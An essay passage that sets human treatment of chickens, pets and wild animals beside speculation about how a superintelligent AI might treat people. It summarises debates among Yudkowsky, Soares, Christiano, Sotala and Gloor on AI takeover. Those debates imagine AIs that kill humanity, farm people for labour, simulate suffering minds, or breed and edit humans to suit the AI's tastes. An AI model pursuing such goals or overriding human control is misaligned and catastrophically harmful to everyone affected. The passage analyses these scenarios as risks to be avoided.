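If only the good of the biotic community mattered, as in Callicott's early theory, culling people would be easier to justify than culling deer, because humans damage these communities more than any other species does. Callicott later answered that people also belong to families and to humanity, and that duties to these come first. This avoids justifying a cull of people, but it means that the good of the community outranks an individual's only when the individual isn't human. An AI that cared about humanity only as a species would have no such exception for individual people.

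Arian Wallach and colleagues (2018) argued that individual animals matter in conservation in *Summoning Compassion to Address the Challenges of Conservation*. Their principles include first doing no harm and valuing every wild animal for its own sake, whether it is native or introduced. *Recognizing animal personhood in compassionate conservation* goes further, arguing that conservationists should regard animals as persons.

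*Recognizing animal personhood in compassionate conservation* quotes several different replies from critics. Russell and colleagues say that killing invasive predators can itself come from compassion, including compassion for the predators. Hayward and colleagues accept concern for individual animals only to the extent that it is compatible with protecting native biodiversity across whole landscapes.

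Hayward's position lets animals' welfare influence how managers kill but not whether they do, much as the three Rs do for experiments. *Consequences Matter* defends conservationists more warmly, saying that they increasingly work to minimise harm and look for alternatives to killing. The fact that managers tested deer repellent and ranked poisons supports that claim. But they could have done both while giving welfare very little weight, since neither required them to accept the loss of any dotterels.

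The strongest reply is that refusing to kill animals can also cause harm. A manager who spares the cats on Stewart Island lets them go on killing dotterels, which are individuals too. *Compassionate Conservation is indistinguishable from traditional forms of conservation in practice* argues that a policy that harms no animal is rarely available, and that killing some animals can reduce the total harm. Wallach, however, has argued that killing rabbits hasn't solved Australia's environmental problems. If both sides are asking which policy does less harm, they disagree about facts, and counting could settle much of the dispute.

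Some researchers do want to add up the effects on individual animals. *Increasing the Awareness of Animal Welfare Science in Marine Mammal Conservation* distinguishes compassionate conservation from "conservation welfare", which aims to improve life for as many of the affected animals as possible. On that view, someone could support killing predators if it left large numbers of prey better off. This defence of culling rests on the welfare of individuals, so it only works if managers add up the suffering on both sides. The managers on Stewart Island counted the birds instead.

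### Lives that nobody manages

Most wild animals fall outside any hunting, pest control or conservation programme. In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a science to study which species can feel, whether their lives contain more enjoyment than suffering, and how people could improve those lives.

One reason for pessimism is that most animals have far more young than can survive. In a stable population, each pair leaves on average two offspring that live to breed. If a pair of frogs produces 5,000 eggs in a lifetime, about 4,998 die before breeding, many as tadpoles that starve or get eaten. Whether a tadpole feels much is unknown, and the argument is weaker for pandas and dotterels, which have far fewer young.

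Ng also built an evolutionary model that seemed to show that suffering outweighs enjoyment in nature. He and Zach Groff later found a mistake in it, and reported in *Does Suffering Dominate Enjoyment in the Animal Kingdom?* (2019) that the corrected model leaves the question open. Bentham's Bulldog is more confident that suffering dominates, writing that most wild animals live short lives that end painfully through starvation, disease or predators. He worries more about their future than about that of farm animals, because most people want to keep nature as it is.

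If he is right about wild lives, preserving a species also preserves whatever its members go through. Suppose a wood holds 1,000 birds, each of which suffers for ten days a year from cold, hunger and parasites. If a developer clears it, the birds have nowhere to go and starve over ten days. The clearance causes 10,000 bird-days of suffering once and prevents 10,000 every year after that. If a conservationist later restored the wood, the yearly suffering would resume.

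The example leaves out the birds' good days, which could outweigh the bad ones. It also assumes that nothing replaces the birds, although a cleared wood often becomes a field full of mice and insects. Improving wild animals' lives without ending them is also difficult. European governments largely eliminated rabies in foxes by scattering bait containing vaccine, mainly to protect people and livestock. This spared many foxes a horrible death, but fox numbers then rose in several countries, so more foxes died of other causes.

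### Concern that backfires

In Tomasik's invented example, Briana campaigns to shrink wild habitats. This backfires for Anthony, who converted her, because he wanted wilderness protected, but it may not backfire if the goal is to reduce suffering. The example shows that two people who both care about animals can want opposite things, but not that concern for animals causes suffering.

Mercy releases are a better example, because they harm the animals that the buyers mean to help. But Tomasik's evidence is thin. Reducing Suffering relies on one magazine article from 2017, in which experts say the process may injure or kill animals. The story about hunters waiting to recapture birds is less direct, since the magazine took it from an article mentioned in the journal *Contemporary Buddhism*. Tomasik doesn't say how many birds are caught or killed.

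Other evidence confirms that people release captive animals on a large scale. According to *Inferring the Provenance of an Alien Species with DNA Barcodes*, people in many parts of Asia have done this for over 1,000 years, and an American turtle that shops sell as food and buyers often set free is now the most common turtle in every river in Taiwan. This is evidence of ecological damage, and it suggests that many of the turtles do well after release.

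The turtles and the birds were also for sale for different reasons. Someone who buys a turtle from a food stall saves it from being eaten, though the stallholder may order another. A bird that a hunter catches only to sell for release would have stayed free if nobody bought birds to release. Someone who gives the bird's welfare real weight and knows where it came from would not buy it. The earlier proof that a larger welfare weight never makes other beings worse off assumes that the agent knows what its choices do, and some of these buyers don't.

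## Whether interest in animals has caused more suffering than indifference

People who buy caged birds in order to free them keep one small trade going. The comparison with AI needs a much larger claim, that people's interest in animals has caused more suffering than their indifference. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Animals in which people take an interest become far more numerous.
2. Their lives contain more suffering than the lives that indifference leaves alone or displaces.
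3. The cause is partial concern, and not merely usefulness and technology.
4. The weight that people do give to animals' welfare doesn't make up the difference.

Judging whether interest in animals has caused more suffering than indifference requires describing what indifference would have looked like. Suppose people were as numerous and well equipped as they are now but had never wanted anything from chickens. Red junglefowl, the wild birds from which people bred chickens, would still live in the forests of southern Asia. They would lose some of that forest to loggers, but there would be no poultry sheds. People's interest in chickens has caused more suffering than indifference would have if the real world contains more suffering than this imagined one.

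### More animals, if people can breed them

The combined weight of different animals is one measure of how far people have favoured some over others. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimated the carbon in every group of living things. Livestock contained about 0.1 billion tonnes, people 0.06 billion and wild mammals 0.007 billion. *The global biomass of wild mammals* (Greenspoon, Krieger and colleagues, 2023), from Milo's laboratory, gave better estimates in live weight. It put wild land mammals at about 20 million tonnes, with a range of 13 to 38 million, or about 3 kg for each person alive. Livestock came to about 630 million tonnes.

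Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) gives estimates for earlier periods. The table shows them in millions of tonnes, alongside Greenspoon and colleagues' figure for wild land mammals today.

| When | Wild land mammals | People and the mammals they keep |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 years ago | 120 | Almost none |
| 1850 | 50 | 200 |
| Now | 20 | 1,100 |

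The older figures are rough. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, a review, criticises the media and environmental groups for largely ignoring how uncertain the prehuman estimate is. The modern figure for wild mammals is also in dispute. Santini and colleagues used a different method and calculated 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) answered in *Reply to Santini et al* that this method gives unreasonably high populations and that about 85 per cent of the weight comes from ten species. Even if Santini's figure is right, livestock outweigh those 158 species by eleven to one.

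According to the Weizmann Institute, where Milo works, the total weight of domesticated mammals has risen by about 400 per cent since 1850, and that of people by about 700 per cent. The recent rapid growth has been in birds and fish. By the FAO's figures, people killed about 6.6 billion chickens for meat in 1961 and now kill more than ten times as many each year.

Weight is a poor guide to suffering, because a cow that weighs two hundred times as much as a hen doesn't suffer two hundred times as much. Poultry make up about 71 per cent of all birds by weight, but wild birds probably still outnumber them. Reducing Suffering's *How Many Wild Animals Are There?* cites estimates of 24 billion chickens and 200 to 400 billion wild birds. A more recent study estimated only 50 billion wild birds, but its range of 3.9 billion to 2.1 trillion is too wide to settle whether they outnumber chickens.

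This doesn't weaken the premise, which compares chickens with what they would have been without people. Nobody has a good count of red junglefowl, but they certainly don't number in the billions. Similarly, there are between 700 million and a billion dogs, which together weigh about as much as all wild land mammals, but only perhaps 250,000 grey wolves, their closest wild relatives.

Human interest can also reduce the number of animals. Whalers were as interested in whales as farmers are in chickens, and whaling left far fewer whales. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that the total weight of wild marine mammals has fallen by about 70 per cent since the 1850s. The same thing is happening to forest animals in Central Africa. According to *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa*, people there ate about 1.1 million tonnes of wild meat in 2022, and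 hunters are probably killing the larger land mammals faster than they can breed.

It probably also happened to most of the world's large animals long before anyone farmed. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* reconstructed the past numbers of 139 surviving species from their genomes. It estimates that large animals became 92 to 95 per cent less abundant over the past 50,000 years, and finds that the spread of people explains the decline better than climate change does. Some of those animals lost their habitat and hunters killed others, but genomes can't show how many died from each cause.

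A farmer who feeds her own hen gets its eggs and chicks, but a whaler who spares a whale, which nobody owns, leaves it for the next ship. People therefore multiply the animals whose breeding they control and tend to deplete the rest. They also deplete the wild animals that live alongside their livestock. In Kenya's rangelands between 1977 and 2016, the number of sheep and goats rose by 76 per cent, while 18 common wild species declined by 68 per cent on average, according to *Extreme Wildlife Declines and Concurrent Increase in Livestock Numbers in Kenya*. So the premise that human interest increases an animal's numbers holds for animals that people breed, but the opposite is often true of animals that people want and don't breed.

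### Deaths by accident

Indifference also kills very large numbers of animals. The best counts are of birds in the United States. Scott Loss and colleagues estimated in two 2014 papers that between 365 and 988 million birds a year die there by flying into buildings, and that vehicles kill between 89 and 340 million. David Pimentel and colleagues (1992) estimated that farm pesticides killed 67 million, though they assumed that a tenth of the exposed birds died. Clara Grilo and colleagues (2020) estimated that vehicles kill about 194 million birds and 29 million mammals a year in Europe.

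The American figures add up to between 0.5 and 1.4 billion accidental bird deaths a year. American plants slaughter about 9.1 billion young chickens a year at the rate of September 2025. Even at the top of the range, the average accidental death would have to involve six and a half times as much pain as a broiler's whole life for the totals to match. If a broiler suffers about 50 hours of disabling pain, the average bird that hits a window or a lorry would have to suffer more than 320 hours of it, or nearly two weeks. Some starve slowly with a broken wing, but most die much sooner.

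Counting mice and other small field animals might change the comparison. Jarvis-Campbell (2025), in *Is Veganism Not Good Enough?*, discusses the argument that some industrial crop farming is wrong for the same reason as factory farming, because it also causes extensive and unnecessary harm to animals. Bob Fischer and Andy Lamey (2018), in *Field Deaths in Plant Agriculture*, calculated that existing estimates imply about 7.3 billion deaths a year in American crop fields. They thought the number was probably much too high, partly because it rests on few field studies and partly because some of the missing mice had moved away or been eaten by predators after the harvest removed their cover. If the number were right, nearly as many animals would die in crop fields as in chicken slaughterhouses, though most of the field animals would have lived free until farming killed them.

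Interest in animals also caused much of this killing. Fishing fleets throw back about 9 million tonnes of unwanted catch a year, according to a 2019 FAO estimate, and an older estimate is that more than 300,000 whales, dolphins and porpoises die in fishing gear each year. The crews would rather not catch dolphins, but they set their nets because they want fish, and without that interest the dolphins would have lived.

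Interest in farm animals has also caused much of the loss of wild habitat. According to *Uncoupling Meat From Animal Slaughter and Its Impacts on Human-Animal Relationships*, livestock occupy 26 per cent of the world's land, a third of arable land grows their feed, and cattle pasture covers 70 per cent of the deforested part of the Amazon. Without that interest, people would have cleared far less forest.

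Like farming, indifference can increase an animal's numbers and make its death worse. Without wanting anything from rats, people feed enormous numbers of them through grain stores and rubbish heaps, then poison them. But people don't cage these rats or breed them for traits that cause them pain.

The evidence for birds and mammals supports the premise about suffering. It's harder to say the same for all animals, because most are very small.

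### What the mites do to the sum

*The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, by Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, estimates that insects, mites and their relatives on land have a dry weight of about 300 million tonnes, with a range of 100 to 500 million. This is about as much as people and livestock together. The Encyclopedia of the Environment gives their number in the soil alone as about 10¹⁹, within a factor of two. That averages nearly 80,000 per square metre of the world's ice-free land, most of them mites and springtails, which are wingless and a millimetre or two long.

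Chickens need land for their feed. Joseph Poore and Thomas Nemecek (2018) estimated that a kilogram of poultry meat takes about 12 square metres of farmland for a year. A broiler that yields 2 kg of meat in 47 days therefore uses nearly 200 square metres throughout its life, almost all of it outside the shed. On average, that much land would hold about 15 million soil arthropods.

Ploughing and spraying probably reduce the number of soil arthropods, though nobody knows by how much, and fertiliser might increase it on poor soils. The table sets the suffering of one chicken on one day at 1, then adds or subtracts the suffering of the soil arthropods gained or lost by growing its feed. The changes in arthropod numbers and the weight of their suffering relative to a chicken's are assumptions.

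| Change in soil arthropods on the land | Suffering of one per day, compared with a chicken's | Net change in suffering per chicken-day |
|---|---|---|
| Any | None | +1 |
| Falls by half | One billionth | +0.99 |
| Falls by half | One ten-millionth | +0.25 |
| Falls by half | One millionth | −6.5 |
| Falls by a tenth | One millionth | −0.5 |
| Rises by a tenth | One millionth | +2.5 |

If the number of mites falls by half, chicken farming reduces total suffering whenever a mite suffers more than one part in 7.5 million as much as a chicken. A chicken has roughly 200 million neurons, so an animal with a thousand neurons has one for every 200,000 of the chicken's. If suffering were proportional to neurons, mites would be far above the threshold. But someone who used the same rule and gave only a one in a hundred chance that mites feel anything would arrive at one part in 20 million, which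 is below it. Counting nematodes, tiny worms far more numerous than mites, would lower the threshold further.

Nobody can fill in that middle column with confidence, and whether the answer is positive or negative depends on it. If mites' lives are pleasant on the whole, removing them reduces welfare as well as suffering.

The calculation has odd consequences for meat. Producing a kilogram of beef from a beef herd uses about 326 square metres of land for a year, 27 times as much as a kilogram of chicken. Someone who counts only the farmed animals would choose beef over chicken, because it involves far fewer animals, and beans over both. Someone who also counts a mite as a millionth as important as a chicken, and thinks farming removes mites, would choose beef over both chicken and beans, because it uses the most land.

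Baumann notes in a footnote that one might say technology has reduced animal suffering overall, because the growth of civilisation has shrunk wild habitats, but he replies that this effect seems purely incidental and so is little guide to future technology. Whether that is a good reply depends on the question. If the question is what people's interest in chickens has actually done, the mites have to be counted, since they are affected whether or not anyone intended it. They can be left out if the question is what to expect from powerful agents who use weaker ones. Growing feed happens to remove huge numbers of small animals on this planet, but another agent's supply chain might just as easily multiply them.

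### Usefulness, technology and malice

Baumann attributes factory farming to technology combined with indifference to the animals' suffering. If he is right, the premise about partial concern is doubtful, because a farmer who wants chicken meat can build a shed for 20,000 birds without having any feelings about them. Farming would then be evidence about any agent that has a use for others and doesn't mind their suffering, including one that had never thought about them until it needed them.

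Technology clearly matters. People kept chickens for thousands of years without treating them very gently, but flocks shut indoors all winter fell ill from lack of sunlight until farmers began adding vitamin D to the feed in the 1920s. Antibiotics and refrigerated lorries came later. Hens' lives could get much worse even if farmers cared about them as much as their grandparents had.

Use matters at least as much, and pigs make a good test of it. Turkey has a modern poultry industry that slaughters more than a billion chickens a year, so it has everything it would need to keep pigs in the same way. It has a few thousand pigs at most, because most Turks are Muslims and don't eat pork. Spain has more than 30 million. There is no reason to think that Turks care more about the welfare of pigs than Spaniards do, and many of them think pigs unclean. Technology plus a low welfare weight produced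 almost no pig farming where nobody wanted the pork. (It didn't spare the chickens.)

So farming needs demand as well as the two things in Baumann's formula. The premise about partial concern then reduces to people wanting something from the animal. This is weaker than it sounds, because any goal can give an agent a reason to use somebody.

Some of the demand does seem to be for the animal itself. Jayson Lusk and two colleagues (2020) asked Americans to choose between burgers at equal prices. Of those who picked one, 72 per cent picked beef from a farm, 23 per cent one of two plant-based burgers and 5 per cent beef grown from cells in a laboratory, which tastes the same as farmed beef as far as anyone can tell. Most people surveyed had never eaten some of these products, so some of the 72 per cent may have been cautious, but the result suggests that a good substitute might not replace farmed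 animals as quickly as one would hope. Several American states have since banned the sale of meat grown from cells, with the support of many ranchers, who could lose sales to it.

Horses show what happens when people no longer need an animal for work but still like it. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules at the peak, shortly before 1920. By 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over the work, it had about 3 million. It now has more than 6 million horses, mostly for riding, racing and showing. The numbers rose again because people like horses, and no machine has replaced them in those uses.

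### Dogs, cats and affection

Pets are the best case for the view that affection makes up for the harm, because people reduce an animal's suffering when they give its welfare a large weight. Americans spent about $40 billion on veterinary care for their pets in 2024, by the pet industry's estimate. People also give pets' welfare more weight than they used to. By the usual estimates, American shelters killed between 12 and 20 million dogs and cats a year in the early 1970s. The ASPCA, an animal welfare charity, puts the number for 2024 at about 607,000, although there are many more pets now. Owners had their animals neutered, and more of them adopted from shelters.

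The same affection has produced dogs that can't breathe properly. A pug or bulldog has a shortened skull with nearly as much soft tissue as a longer one, and this tissue blocks the airway. Nai-Chieh Liu and colleagues (2017) examined 604 dogs and found that about 65 per cent of pugs, 59 per cent of French bulldogs and 51 per cent of bulldogs had the resulting disease, obstructive airway syndrome. Owners who suspected a problem may have been keener to take part, so the true shares could be lower. However, Dan O'Neill and colleagues (2022) also found a much higher risk when they compared the veterinary records of about 16,000 British pugs with those of other dogs. The pugs' odds of being diagnosed with the syndrome were 54 times as high.

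These owners love their dogs. Rowena Packer and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,168 owners of the same three breeds, and 93 per cent said they would own the breed again. In an earlier and much smaller study, Packer and colleagues (2012) found that 58 per cent of the owners of dogs with clear signs of the disease said their dog had no breathing problem. Many thought snoring was normal for the breed. In 2022 the French bulldog became the most registered breed in the United States, replacing the Labrador, which had held the position for 31 years.

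Owners' concern comes too late to prevent this, but governments can act sooner. The Netherlands forbids breeding from dogs whose muzzles are too short. In 2023 Norway's Supreme Court ruled that breeding Cavalier King Charles spaniels, many of which have hereditary heart disease, broke the animal welfare law, but it allowed bulldog breeding to continue.

Affection for one kind of animal can also harm others. Loss and two colleagues (2013) estimated that cats kill between 1.3 and 4 billion birds and between 6.3 and 22.3 billion mammals a year in the United States. Strays do most of the killing, but there would be few stray cats in America if nobody had wanted cats. Using the middle of each estimated range, cats kill more birds than roads and windows combined. Pets also eat farm animals. Gregory Okin (2017) calculated that American dogs and cats get about a third as many calories from animal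 products as Americans do, though much of that is offal that people won't eat.

Pets are still not a major part of the total. There are more than thirty farmed land animals for each dog, so this would be true even if every dog suffered as much as a broiler. The weight people give to farm animals matters most, and it is small. Campaigners can be proudest of the move away from cages for hens. The European Union and the United States together have about 360 million hens outside cages. If all of them would otherwise be in cages, and each is spared 275 hours of disabling pain, Welfare Footprint's lower estimate, the move spares them about 100 billion hours over their laying lives. The world's 75 billion or so meat chickens have about 3,750 billion hours of such pain in a single year, if each has the 50 hours estimated for an ordinary broiler.

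The disabling pain that the reform has removed is therefore less than 3 per cent of what meat chickens go through every year. This ratio is rough, because many of those chickens are slower-growing breeds or live in countries where nobody has measured their pain, but even tripled it would be below a tenth. Baumann writes that weak human benevolence "might go a long way", and it has for hens in aviaries, but it has not come close to offsetting the suffering of farm animals as a whole.

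### The claim that survives

The argument holds for a kind of animal only if people want something they can't or won't get without it, control its breeding, and are willing to give up little for its welfare. Chickens, pigs and farmed fish meet all three conditions.

People's interest in chickens has caused far more suffering than indifference would have. Suppose 100 million red junglefowl would be alive if people had never wanted chickens, which is a generous estimate. There are 24 billion chickens alive, so each junglefowl would have to suffer 240 times as much as the average chicken for the totals to be equal. Wild birds do go hungry and get eaten, but chickens are in pain for a good part of their waking lives, and a junglefowl couldn't suffer 240 times as much as that. This is true even if chickens' lives are worth living, because the claim is only about how much they suffer.

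The claim that interest in animals has caused more suffering than indifference doesn't extend to animals that people want but can't breed, such as whales, which mostly became scarce. It also doesn't show that affection is dangerous in itself, since breeding flat-faced dogs is a small problem compared with raising broiler chickens, which farmers can do without any affection. Nobody knows whether the claim is true for all animals together, including those in the soil.

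## The same argument applied to AI and people

People would be in the chickens' position if an AI wanted something it couldn't or wouldn't get without them, controlled how many of them there were, and gave up little to make their lives better. A superintelligence would probably have that control, since nobody could stop it from deciding who had children or how many digital minds to run. It is much harder to guess what it would want from people and how much of that it would give up for their welfare.

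### What an AI might want from people

| Animal | Possible counterpart | What the AI would want | How people could come to suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hen | Human workers, or digital copies of them | Labour | Unhappy workers get more done |
| Laboratory monkey | People, or simulations of people, in experiments | Knowledge of how people react | The reactions include fear and pain |
| Giant panda | A protected human population | The survival of the species | The AI looks after the population and neglects its members |
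| Pug | People bred as companions | Company, praise or a pleasing appearance | The traits the AI likes are bad for the people who have them |
| Ants on a building site | People in the way of something else | Nothing | The AI takes the land, air and water they live on |

An AI is unlikely to keep human workers for long. One of the two central points of *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. Once it is capable enough, a machine that can design other machines would sooner build a robot than feed and house a person. Digital copies of human brains would be more attractive, since they would need only computers and electricity.

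The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2014 that nobody can be sure such copies would work best when happy, and that anxious ones might get more done. Sotala and Gloor contrast this with the view of the economist Robin Hanson, who expects the copies to spend most of their time working but to be generally happy. They object that his optimism depends on economic pressure happening to favor well-being. Economic pressure on farms favors welfare only up to a point, as in McInerney's curve of welfare against productivity.

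An AI with no other interest in people might still make them suffer in experiments. Bostrom suggested that an AI might simulate people in enough detail to make them conscious, put them in different situations to learn about psychology or sociology, and destroy them afterwards. It might also simulate the history of life on Earth, perhaps to estimate its chances of meeting other civilisations, and so repeat the suffering of wild animals.

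Singer and Rachels's dilemma about animal experiments also applies to simulated people. A simulated person is informative only if it reacts as a real person would, but the more exactly it copies a person's reactions to pain, the harder it is to be confident that it feels none. However, an AI might not need such a close copy and might predict well how people react to bad news without simulating anyone who experiences it, just as a forecaster can predict rain without modelling every drop.

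Some people hope that an AI would protect humanity as conservationists protect nature. In *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, another part of the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people protect the parts of nature they happen to like, campaigning for pandas but neglecting the giant earwig. With better technology, people might alter the wasps and flies whose larvae eat their way out of living animals, so that the larvae numbed their victims or grew in plants. An AI with a similar drive might change whatever it found abhorrent in people, and make a new breed of humans without music or without loneliness.

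Editing people in this way could destroy much of what they value without making them suffer. Humans who couldn't feel lonely, for example, would presumably suffer less. A conservationist AI would be more likely to cause suffering by neglect, because it could reach its target for the population while individual people did badly, like the lynx that starved in Colorado.

People often quote Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying that lucky humans might become the machines' pets. Whether they would be lucky depends on what the AI liked about them. Developers train chatbots partly on whether people approve of their answers, so if training went slightly wrong, it might produce an AI that wanted approval for its own sake. That AI might breed people who were very easily pleased, and they could be happy enough. Or it might keep people anxious, because anxious people would be more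 grateful for its reassurance. Nobody knows whether training could produce an AI that would do either.

*Suffering-focused AI safety* (Gloor, 2016) describes a version of Tomasik's not quite happy minds, in which an AI provides bad conditions for human-like beings because of a programming mistake or a loophole. Breeders did something similar on a small scale when they worked towards a description of a good-looking pug and produced dogs that struggled to breathe.

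### The inference from animals

With these cases in view, the argument that partial concern for people would be worse than indifference needs five premises:

1. An AI far more capable than people will control how many people there are and how they live.
2. It will want people, or minds like theirs, for something.
3. What it wants will conflict with their having good lives.
4. It will give up little to improve those lives.
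5. An AI that wanted nothing from people would cause less suffering, both to people and to any other minds it made.

The evidence from farming bears mainly on the conflict and the small sacrifice. The treatment of chickens shows that an agent can badly harm the beings it wants without meaning to, and that giving their welfare some weight may not prevent this. It provides no evidence about what an AI will want, which depends on how people build and train it. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would want people at all. Christiano thinks it might care about them a little, and that a little could be enough. Sotala, Gloor and Tomasik give reasons to question whether an indifferent AI would cause less suffering.

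If we count only people's suffering, indifference looks much better than partial concern, because death ends the suffering. Suppose an indifferent AI kills all eight billion people, and each spends a week (168 hours) in agony first. Another AI keeps eight billion people alive, but each has one hour of equally severe pain a day. After 168 days, the second AI has caused as much suffering as the first, and the pain may continue indefinitely.

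The calculation leaves out everything else that matters in a life. Many people would choose an hour of pain a day over death, and they could accept the arithmetic and still think extinction was far worse.

### Caring slightly in the wrong way

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI built with anything like present methods to have strange goals and to kill everyone in pursuing them. They discuss partial concern for people mainly to argue against relying on it. In their supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they warn against treating alignment as a single scale. An AI that behaves well 95 per cent of the time isn't therefore 95 per cent good, and won't necessarily leave people a generous share of the universe.

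Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that has every human value except the love of novelty, to show how much one missing value can matter. It works out the best possible day and repeats it forever. They don't think this would happen, because engineers who could instil all the other values would almost surely be able to stop the AI before they had finished.

Their AI learns from its training text a slight preference for free people getting what they want, and spends perhaps a billionth of the universe's resources on satisfying it. They point out in a footnote that even this story needs the further assumption that the AI favours the things people speak well of. Otherwise it would care about hell about as much as heaven.

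Besides the AIs described earlier, which grant any wish or keep people apart for their safety, the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* lists several more ways for this preference to go wrong. The AI might:

- satisfy people's spite and vengefulness along with their kinder wishes, and fill a small world with pain and cruelty;
- hold people for tens of thousands of years to the values of the 2020s, when AI training began in earnest;
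- let people grow and change, but steer them towards its own peculiar tastes;
- copy people's brains into a computer and leave them alone, so that whoever first mastered the simulation ruled it permanently;
- decide that nearly all living things count as people, and build a paradise for nematodes.

Only some of these futures would involve much suffering. A paradise for worms or an endlessly repeated best day would contain little, but a world of satisfied grudges or one ruled by a dictator nobody could remove could contain a great deal. The AI wouldn't need to have any use for people to cause this suffering. It would be trying to give them what they wanted, and they would be unable to correct it.

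Yudkowsky and Soares think that if events took such a path at all, it would be a much weirder one. The examples show that a wish on people's behalf can go wrong in many ways, but not how often it would. An equally imaginative person could list several harmless versions of the same wish, so the examples are most useful against people who assume that any concern at all would be enough.

### Whether a tiny kindness would be enough

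Christiano argued for a little hope in a 2023 online exchange with Soares. He thought an AI takeover could well kill billions of people and humanity should try hard to avoid one. But he objected to the confident claim that an AI would care so little about people that it would kill them all just to use their atoms.

Christiano's evidence was the way people treat weaker creatures. He argued that people care a little about what actual cows want, and try not to do things that a cow would find perverse. If they merely liked the look of cows, some carefully designed cow-shaped object would suit them better. They kill cows for substantial gains, but wouldn't for arbitrarily small ones. He thought people would give much more than a millionth of their resources to protecting the preferences of whatever weak creatures existed, though cows would get only a small part of that. On his view, people's welfare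 weight for animals is small but positive, and people feel more than regard for them.

Even a tiny weight on people's interests could matter a great deal if an AI had vast resources. The Earth receives slightly less than half a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could use all of the Sun's output would give up only that fraction of its energy by leaving people their daylight. But it would give up a much larger share of its resources at the start, when the Earth was most of what it had. Christiano himself thought people might die in the rush to build industry or in conflict, even if the AI had some concern for them.

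Christiano also had to explain why an AI would be kind at all. Soares and Yudkowsky think human kindness came from accidents of human history that training won't repeat. He answered that no one was trying to produce kindness during human evolution either, and that AI systems face pressures that could plausibly produce it. They learn to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and their developers select them for behaving kindly, or at least for seeming to.

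Christiano also considered the objection that people single out kindness only because they happen to have it. That would be a good objection to someone who liked art and predicted that AIs would like art too. But any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether it would be kind to them, so the question isn't peculiar to humans. He acknowledged that he still had only one example of a mind like ours to reason from.

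The opposing argument Christiano found most compelling was that evolution shaped people's kindness when they weren't very clever, and might have removed it if the same pressures had continued as they became cleverer. Developers, by contrast, keep training an AI as its abilities grow. Christiano thought this would matter only if kindness was a disadvantage in training, but agreed that an AI trained for long enough on such cases would lose its kindness.

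In his reply, Soares called caring about what weaker beings want "pseudokindness", because he thought the word "kindness" suggested too much. He said that such caring can take many forms. An AI that tries to satisfy a baby's preferences, for example, has to decide whether the baby should grow up. There are many ways to answer such questions, and he thought people would be content with very few of them.

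He doubted that even people have the simple sort of concern that Christiano described. He said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could instead satisfy them in a way that eventually led the fish to learn the meaning of friendship. He expected that people who met a young alien species would teach it about friendship before granting its wishes. So an agent with a small concern for others tends to pursue whatever similar project its other values prefer, and an AI's other values might be very unlike ours.

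Christiano answered that a helper can ask the creatures what they want, and that most people would try something else if they found that the creatures hated their plan. He imagined a weaker species waiting for humans to arrive. One member thinks the humans might leave them a trillionth of the universe. Another is sure the humans will remake their society in a way as bad as murder. Christiano thought this second fear was mistaken about normal people, though perhaps not about some utilitarians. He argued that a little respect for self-determination is enough to avoid killing people, without a full theory of what those people would want after ideal reflection.

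Soares described a different sort of failure, in which the aliens' preferences aren't quite consistent, so they agree to each step and end up somewhere they would have refused to go at the start. He gave the example of teenagers with foolish philosophies who might commit themselves permanently if somebody gave them the power. Another participant asked why a helper who was worried about this wouldn't leave the aliens alone.

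The argument that an AI should ask people first seems to me the better one when the danger is murder, because nearly everyone would say no. Asking protects people much less when they consent to a long series of small changes. Leaving people alone would avoid both problems, but the AI has to be willing to do without whatever they and their planet could provide.

Soares had expected a misaligned AI to kill people, but by the end of the exchange he had moved somewhat towards the view that it would keep them and warp them in some direction it preferred. He also thought it might confine people and hand them power before they were wise enough to use it. He wasn't sure which view he would settle on. Christiano accepted that an AI with a kindness of one part in a trillion might only store copies of people's minds, but he didn't think anyone would have to die at one part in a billion.

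Christiano's argument is strongest for an AI that would gain almost nothing by harming people, and much weaker for one that has a use for them. People do spend more than a millionth of their resources on animals' welfare, but they spend far more on raising and eating animals. The hypothetical farmer with a welfare weight of 0.1 cared about his birds but treated them exactly as a farmer with no concern for them would. An AI's slight kindness could therefore save people if the AI only wanted their atoms, but do nothing for them if it wanted their labour or reactions.

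### Whether an indifferent AI would cause less suffering

An AI can be indifferent to people and still make heavy use of other minds. An AI whose only goal is making paperclips would treat people as a builder treats ants whose nest is on the building site, but it may treat the workers it builds for itself more as a farmer treats chickens.

Sotala and Gloor argue that the robots or software agents an AI builds to work for it might suffer. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour, which is some evidence that it is a simple way to do so. An AI might build its workers to feel pain if that made them work better, and if it didn't care about them, it would have no reason to look for a gentler design.

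The AI's workers might not get much pleasure in return. Sotala and Gloor cite the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as running away, while joy encourages play and exploration, which build a creature's skills and friendships. An AI that met all its workers' needs and wanted to stay in control of them might have little use for workers with friendships. It might never create suffering minds by accident if suffering requires something as complicated as a particular kind of self-model, but it could create enormous numbers of them if simple programs can suffer.

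Gloor thinks that an AI's goals matter here even if they have nothing to do with people. A paperclip maximiser gives up some paperclips whenever it spends resources on simulations or guards, so it has a reason to limit both. An AI that only wanted to protect a single paperclip, or to receive a high reward signal, would have almost all its resources left over for research and defence. Gloor considers the reward-seeking kind a particular risk with reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by rewarding it. He adds that an AI with such a modest goal might be easier to bargain with.

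By contrast, an AI whose goal is to have many human-like beings would spend most of its resources on them. This is like the difference between animal research and farming. Researchers can stop using animals once they have their answer, but people keep wanting meat, and farming involves far more animals.

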